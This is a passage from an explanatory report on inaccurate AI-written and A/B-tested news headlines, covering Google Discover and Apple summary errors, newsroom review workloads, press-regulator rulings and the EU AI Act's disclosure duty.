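But shortening a story can produce the same errors without any attempt to attract clicks. The Ars Technica headline had 16 words and Google's version had four. A four-word title has room for a subject, a verb and perhaps an object, so words such as "not", "may" and "at one German shop" are cut first, although they are often what makes a claim true.

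Apple's notification summaries are a useful comparison because Apple had little reason to seek clicks. Its software condensed groups of notifications into a line or two on the iPhone's lock screen, partly so that people wouldn't have to open them all. In November 2024 a summary of New York Times alerts included "Netanyahu arrested", although the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In December the BBC complained about a summary of its own alerts that included "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had not shot himself. In January another summary of BBC alerts described Luke Littler as the world darts champion before he had played the final.

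Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps later in January 2025. It brought them back that year with a warning that they could change a headline's meaning. When Google's test came to light, Techdirt's *Like Apple, Google’s AI News Tech Misinterprets Stories, Generates Gibberish Headlines* (2025) compared the two companies' mistakes.

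"Netanyahu arrested" and "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" both leave out the detail that limits the claim. Apple's errors therefore weaken the case that clicks caused Google's, though they don't prove that the length limit was the cause. Apple used a model small enough to run on a phone, and a better model might have been accurate at the same length. Short titles can also be accurate. In the invented Marsh Lane story, the accurate headline "Boiler shuts school" is shorter than the misleading "School shuts after inspection".

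Shortening doesn't fully explain "Steam Machine price revealed" either, because "revealed" adds a claim that wasn't in the original headline. Language models learn from web text, including headlines that people wrote to win clicks. A model could pick up "price revealed" as a normal way to describe a product, even if nobody trained it to attract readers. Google hasn't explained how its system chooses words, so this is only a possible cause.

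### How often the titles are wrong

Nobody outside Google knows the error rate of its AI titles. Hollister's January article criticises about ten, but he didn't count the acceptable ones. The rate would be 10% if he had seen 100 titles in the preceding weeks, and 1% if he had seen 1,000. His first report said that some titles, such as "Origami model wins prize" and "Hyundai, Kia gain share", seemed fine.

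The examples also come from a narrow group of journalists, most of whom cover technology or games. Several found errors on their own outlets' stories. They were well placed to notice mistakes, but Discover personalises its feed, so they probably saw few titles about crime, health or local politics. They also had an interest in the outcome. Hollister disclosed that The Verge's owner, Vox Media, is suing Google over its advertising technology. Anyone can confirm the individual errors by comparing a title with its story, but these limits are a reason not to treat the examples as a representative sample.

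The nearest error rate is for AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. CJR cites a New York Times report that one in ten of their answers was incorrect. The rate for Discover titles could be higher or lower, because answering a question involves finding the right information as well as condensing it.

Google hasn't published how it measures "user satisfaction". It could survey users, count taps, or track how often people return to the feed. None of these would reliably detect a false title, and neither would the measures newsrooms use in headline tests.

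It is also unknown whether Google tests titles against each other or trains its model on clicks. The company told CJR that it runs tens of thousands of live experiments a year, and one stated aim of the Search test was "facilitating engagement with web content". Engagement may therefore influence the wording, but no public evidence shows that it does. The Discover case shows that a large platform can give readers false titles under publishers' names. Demonstrating accuracy drift would require error rates from at least two points in time, which the case doesn't provide.

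### Who pays for a wrong title

When a platform writes a misleading title, much of the risk of losing readers' trust can fall on the publisher. Readers see the publisher's name and picture, but 9to5Google found that the warning "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" is hidden until they tap "See more". PC Gamer ran an article asking readers not to blame it for Google's titles. Jim Fisher, who wrote the PCMag article on drones, told Hollister that the false title made him "feel icky".

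Google bears some of the harm if people stop trusting Discover, but a reader who blames PCMag for a rewritten headline has less reason to blame the feed. *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's guidance is for other sites to check AI-generated text, including titles, by hand.

Publishers can't easily find the errors. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)*, which is available to only some sites, shows how often links to a page appeared in Discover's AI features, broken down by page, country and date. It doesn't list the titles shown with those links. An editor could learn from it that thousands of people saw a link to the drone article, but not that the link had a false title.

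Publishers also can't easily give up Discover. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers that found Discover's share of their Google traffic rose from 37% to about 68%. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features without a penalty elsewhere in Search. Google's opt-out control also covers AI Overviews in Discover. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) set a deadline of 3 December 2026, with three more months for a page-by-page control. Google must also provide figures for both clicks and appearances.

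The order requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content "clearly and accurately". CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains that this should help readers check whether the content is true and help publishers protect their brands. The wording might cover a card that credits PCMag with a claim its article denies, but a false title with the right source beside it could still comply. The CMA also decided not to require a dedicated complaints system for attribution, though Google must explain how publishers can report errors. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google published a document on attribution and factuality in its AI search features in November.

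Opting out protects a publisher's name better than it protects readers. If PCMag had withdrawn its drone article, Google could still have written "US reverses foreign drone ban" from other outlets' reports. The card would not have carried PCMag's name, but it also would not have linked to an article that corrected the mistake.

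## Editors' approval, newsroom policy and outside rules

Google could put a false title on PCMag's drone story without anyone at PCMag seeing it first. On a publisher's own site, staff have several chances to stop a bad headline. They can keep a story out of testing, reject a variant before readers see it, overrule the test's winner, or check old winners for patterns. If these checks fail, they can publish a correction. Press regulators also rule on misleading headlines, and since August 2026 the EU has required publishers to disclose some AI-written text.

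### Approving variants before the test

When Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed people who ran headline tests in 2018, journalists still wrote the variants. Reporters and editors usually worked on them together, or an editor at least saw them. Interviewees consistently left accuracy to the editorial staff, though one thought newspapers had confused ethics with caution so much that it seemed "ethical to almost be dull". Another liked having test data in disagreements with editors because both sides accepted it as an "objective third party". An editor who objects to a misleading variant may therefore have only a judgement about what readers will infer to set against the test data.

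Approval matters more when a model writes the variants, because it may be the first time anyone compares the headline with the story.

An editor who approves variants one at a time can also miss differences between them. Hagar and Diakopoulos mention a New York Post test of five headlines for one story. One was "Is watching porn harmful to your health?" and another was "This is what porn does to your brain". The second claims an effect that the first only raises as a question. An editor needs to check that the story supports the strongest claim in the set, because the headline making that claim may well win the test.

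Norway's largest newspaper, VG, checks AI-suggested headlines in several stages. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a model that suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them, and in October it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. The second model's rejection rate does not measure how many wrong headlines reached readers.

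Trattner, whose research centre receives funding from VG's owner, asked three Norwegian news organisations how much work human checking takes. None had measured it. The best estimates came from Jan Stian Vold, development editor at the regional daily Bergens Tidende, and were for short AI versions of finished articles. Vold thought a reporter needed between a few seconds and two minutes to check one, compared with three to five minutes to write it by hand, and that an editor's check added a minute or two. Vold also estimated that about one in ten needed a fix, but "almost never" because of a hallucination.

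A colleague at the parent company called hallucinations "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content in general. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors, and that someone who knows the material may spot them faster. Writing headlines is also a narrow task, so the estimates are mildly encouraging for newsrooms where the reporter checks the headline.

### How long the checking takes

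The time a newsroom needs each day is

stories × (time to read the story + variants per story × time per variant).

For illustration, the table assumes 200 stories a day, three minutes to read a story, 15 seconds to compare a headline with it, and five seconds to approve a headline without reading the story. Reading time is zero for the reporter who wrote the story and for a reviewer who looks only at the headlines.

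| Who checks | 2 variants | 5 variants | 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who sees only headlines | 0.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Reporters who wrote the stories | 1.7 hours | 4.2 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Editor who has to read each story | 11.7 hours | 14.2 hours | 18.3 hours |

The reporters' total is spread across many people and, with five variants, comes to 75 seconds a story. The editor's 14 hours would take two people a full day, so a newsroom that gives the whole job to one audience editor has in effect decided that the editor won't read the stories.

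Editors can save most of the review time by reading only the headlines, but they then lose most of the benefit of reviewing. Suppose 50 of the day's 1,000 variants mislead, and 10 of those can be spotted from their tone. Without the stories, even a careful reviewer could reliably stop only those 10. "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School" would probably pass. The newsroom's records would also not show whether the reviewer had read the story.

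### Tired reviewers and general policies

The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* draws on conversations with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Almost every newsroom still relied on human review as its main safeguard, but several people described the strain this put on staff. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said the middle managers who would have to do the work were already "super packed". At Scroll, an Indian news site, staff were getting tired from checking AI output closely, so the site limited how much each person reviews. The article gives no figures on whether staff now catch more errors.

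Reviewers may also trust a model too readily. The Reuters Institute cites a working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave on "cognitive surrender". In three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and their confidence still rose. An editor who has read the story is more likely to resist this than one who relies on the model to learn what the story says.

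A second reviewer may help less than expected. If two reviewers each miss 30% of misleading headlines, and their misses are unrelated, only 9% get past both. But a headline that misleads by implication is likely to fool both reviewers, and the second has less reason to check carefully if they know a colleague has approved it. If the second reviewer misses everything the first missed, 30% still get through.

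Written policies rarely settle these details. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research review, found that policies on new technologies tend to set out principles without much practical guidance. It recommends that policies also cover tools from outside suppliers, which would include most headline-testing software. The Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 has fairly concrete guidelines, which require a manual check of every summary written by a language model before it is published. A useful policy on headline tests would also specify who checks the headlines, whether they must have read the story, and how many variants they can reasonably handle.

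Little research exists to help editors write a newsroom policy. In the note to Dungee's review of how newsrooms evaluate AI tools, Amy Mitchell says several questions still need studies, including how well human review and correction work.

### Keeping stories out of tests and overruling winners

Some of the people Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed had cut back on testing because they had learned what they wanted to know or wanted to save tests for broader questions. Some smaller sites had stopped because they had too few readers to get a clear result. A rule designed for accuracy would instead keep stories out of testing if a misleading headline could do the most harm there, such as those about criminal suspects, medicines or pensions.

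The benefit of excluding stories from testing depends on how strongly readers favour misleading headlines. In the earlier example with two variants per test, one variant in ten misleads. If misleading variants always win, excluding 100 stories prevents about nine misleading headlines. If they win 54% of the time, it prevents fewer than one. Either way, about ten of the 100 untested headlines would still mislead, because the rule doesn't check headlines for accuracy. The publisher also loses the extra clicks that testing would bring to those stories.

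Editors can veto a winning headline only after readers have chosen it. In two of the newsrooms in the 2018 interviews, the software installed the winner automatically. One system notified whoever had set up the test, but nobody had to approve the result, which made quality rules harder to enforce. In other newsrooms, journalists often made the final decision. One interviewee's newsroom sometimes kept a vaguer headline on the article page and used a more explicit one on social media.

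Letting editors veto the winning headline requires one check per story instead of one per variant, and in theory it works about as well. Suppose 5% of variants are misleading, each test has five variants, and editors catch 80% of the misleading headlines they check at either stage. If misleading variants always beat accurate ones, checking every variant before the test leaves about 5.1% of stories with a misleading winner. Checking only the winner, and replacing it with an accurate headline if editors find it misleading, leaves 4.5%.

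Editors may catch fewer misleading headlines after the test, because rejecting a winner means giving up a gain that everyone can see on a dashboard. Hagar and Diakopoulos don't report how often anyone rejected a winner. Some readers will also have seen the misleading version during the test. A newsroom short of time could have reporters look quickly at every variant, then have an editor who has read the story check the winner before it goes to all readers.

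### Checking old winners

Some problems are visible only across many texts. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that a tendency such as overusing male pronouns in translation can be seen in 10,000 texts but not in one. Similarly, an editor could reasonably approve one headline with "shocking" in it without noticing that nearly half the site's headlines use the word.

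To review past tests, a newsroom would take winning and losing headlines from the same tests and have reviewers check them against their stories without knowing which had won. If 5% of losers and 8% of winners were misleading, it would need just over 1,000 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Under the table's assumptions, that would take about 60 hours of work. The review should ideally happen before the winners go into a model's prompt or training data, because removing a misleading example then is easier than later finding the headlines that imitate it.

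No newsroom appears to have published such a review, but CNET's experience with AI-drafted articles suggests what one could find. Its editors expanded and edited the drafts of 77 short explainers on personal finance before publishing them. After one drew criticism for factual errors, the team audited them all and corrected 41, according to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026). CNET said only a small number needed substantial correction. The episode dates from 2022 and 2023 and concerns whole articles, so the rate is weak evidence about headlines written by current models. Still, it shows that editors can approve a lot of flawed AI text and then find the flaws when they check it again.

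### AI mistakes that became public

Tobitt's article for Press Gazette is a running list of the main cases in which AI use in journalism has gone wrong. In mid-October 2026 it had 33 entries, mostly about fake authors, invented quotations and undisclosed use of AI. None concerned an AI-written headline that misstated its story.

Bristol Live published a Facebook post that ended with what looked like a chatbot's offer to "generate some alternative headlines". The Telegraph ran an article with a paragraph, apparently from an AI tool, that introduced "two additional subheads". The Australian site Crikey removed articles by a contributor who had broken its rules by asking ChatGPT for alternative subheadings, among other things. Human approval should at least include reading the final text to the end, and it seems that nobody did so at Bristol Live or The Telegraph.

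Other entries describe newsrooms that skipped their own checks. The Danish newspaper Politiken required a person to approve AI-assisted fact boxes, but it published one that nobody had verified and that contained several errors. According to the Politico staff union's account of an arbitration decision, quoted by Press Gazette, AI summaries ran on the homepage without human editing and outside the normal content system. Politico didn't correct their errors. Headline variants are often kept in separate testing software, so they could also miss a newsroom's usual checks and corrections.

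The lack of cases involving headlines is weak evidence that AI headlines are accurate. A slightly misleading headline rarely causes a scandal, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Press-council rulings

UK rulings on misleading headlines are common. In June 2025 Birmingham Live, a site owned by the publisher Reach, told drivers with cruise control to press a button or "face £73 charge in June". There was no charge, but a full tank of petrol cost about £73 and cruise control can save fuel. *02269-25 A man v birminghammail.co.uk* (2025) records that the regulator, IPSO, twice asked what care the site had taken over the headline, and the site said it had nothing to add. IPSO refused to close the complaint without an explanation, and gave the lack of one as one of its reasons for finding a breach. A publisher that kept a record of who checked a headline,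 and against what, could have answered IPSO's question.

In another case, Birmingham Live wrote that pensioners were "set to receive" the state pension for "just three years". The article was about a proposal to raise the pension age and its possible effect in Blackpool, where men's life expectancy is low. Reach argued that readers should take the headline together with the article, but IPSO disagreed. It had already rejected that argument when the Mirror used a figure for one district of Middlesbrough in a headline about UK children. Press Gazette's *Mirror headline claiming six out of seven UK kids live in poverty* covers that ruling. Harbottle & Lewis' *The hero or the villain* explains that IPSO took the same view of Mail Online's homepage pictures, which made a security guard who had stopped a knife attack look like the attacker.

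These rulings suit headline testing well, because many people see a variant on the homepage and never open the story. They would be hard to enforce against a losing variant, though, because it may be online for only 20 minutes and a reader who wanted to complain would need a screenshot.

No IPSO ruling appears to concern a headline known to be AI-written. Such a headline would still fall under IPSO's code, which covers all published content "whatever tools are used in its creation", according to IPSO's standards policy officer, Steigenberger, in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* Ndlovu (2024) reports in *Publications are responsible for AI errors* that South Africa's Press Council took the same position in 2024 and added that people must check any AI-generated material.

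But the rulings can't show how often AI is involved, because publishers don't always explain what happened. Birmingham Live stayed silent, and The Telegraph declined to tell IPSO how it came to publish an article about school fees, citing confidential internal investigations. The Express, however, blamed human error for a headline about "millions" of people facing an £8,000 "tax raid", Press Gazette reported. The new tax on school fees would affect fewer than 500,000 families.

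IPSO rulings don't seem to be a strong deterrent. Tobitt (2026), in *Reach website rapped over 'significantly misleading' pensions headline*, counts four Birmingham Live headlines ruled misleading in just over a year, and 12 upheld complaints against the Express in 2025. IPSO published two of the Birmingham Live decisions in February 2025, but the site still ran the cruise-control headline in June and the pensions headline in August. It might have misled readers more often without those decisions.

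Headline corrections also come late. Birmingham Live corrected the cruise-control story 12 days after publishing it, and IPSO accepted this as prompt because the site had known of the complaint for only a week. Most people who saw the headline had probably moved on by then. The replacement said drivers "could save up to £73", but they would save that much only by using a whole tank less fuel over an unstated period. In principle, a site could use testing software to show a correction to the readers who saw a misleading headline. Parse.ly's tool, for instance, records which variant each browser received.

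### The EU's duty to disclose AI text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the Act's rules for high-risk systems are on hold but this duty is not. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* sets out the exception that matters most to publishers, who don't have to disclose AI use if the text has been through human review or editorial control and someone holds responsibility for it.

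The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on the duty in July. According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, they interpret the exception strictly:

- Reviewers must examine the substance of the text, including its facts. Superficial, formal or automated checks don't count.
- If AI changes the text substantially after an editor has signed it off, the exception no longer applies.
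- The public must be able to identify who holds editorial responsibility.

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that matters of public interest include politics, health, consumer safety, and financial or scientific developments. An AI-written headline on a pensions story would therefore seem to need a label or a proper review. Approving five headlines in 25 seconds without seeing the article probably wouldn't count as a proper review, and neither would a check by another model. Software that picks between approved variants shouldn't cause a problem, because it doesn't write anything. A tool that added new AI variants during the test probably would, unless someone reviewed those too. Courts could read the exception differently, since the Commission's guidelines don't bind them.

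Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI at Czech Television and helped develop the EU's code of practice on AI transparency, doubts that the exception will work well. She told the Reuters Institute that it is easy to skip checking the sources and end up with an almost finished piece. The story carries no label whether the review was careful or careless, so outsiders cannot tell which it was.

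The duty concerns where text came from, so a headline can comply even if it is false. The inaccurate "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School" would meet the rule if it carried an AI label. An AI-written headline with neither a label nor a review could breach the rule even if it were accurate.

### What labels do to trust

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested the effect of labelling headlines as AI-generated in two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label lowered headlines' accuracy ratings and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". People assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision.

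*"Or they could just not use it?"* (Toff and Simon, 2023) found a similar loss of trust among Americans who read AI-generated news articles labelled as such, although they didn't rate the articles themselves as less accurate or fair. Listing the sources behind an article largely removed the effect.

A label that lowers belief in true and false headlines alike doesn't help readers tell them apart. Requiring one could still improve accuracy indirectly. Publishers who expect a label to reduce trust in them have a reason to use the exception to avoid it, and using the exception properly means checking each headline's facts. But they could also claim it after a token check. Neither experiment examined what publishers do, so the effect of disclosure rules on accuracy is unknown.

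### Ranking the measures

No controlled study has tested whether any of these measures makes headlines more accurate. The table ranks them by the strength of the available evidence, not necessarily in the order a newsroom should adopt them.

| Measure | Best evidence on accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Review of past winners | CNET's audit led to corrections on 41 of 77 AI-drafted articles that editors had approved | Only recommended for headline tests |
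| Approval by someone who knows the story | Interviews, and one editor's estimates for summaries | In use |
| Corrections and regulators' rulings | Documented corrections, but repeated breaches by the same sites | In use |
| Veto over the winner | Interviews confirm that newsrooms have it, not that it catches errors | In use in some newsrooms |
| Limits on each reviewer's workload | Reports of fatigue, with no error counts | In use at Scroll |
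| AI labels | Experiments on trust, not on publishers' accuracy | Required in the EU, with exceptions |
| Limits on which stories to test | Hypothetical calculations | Only recommended as an accuracy measure |
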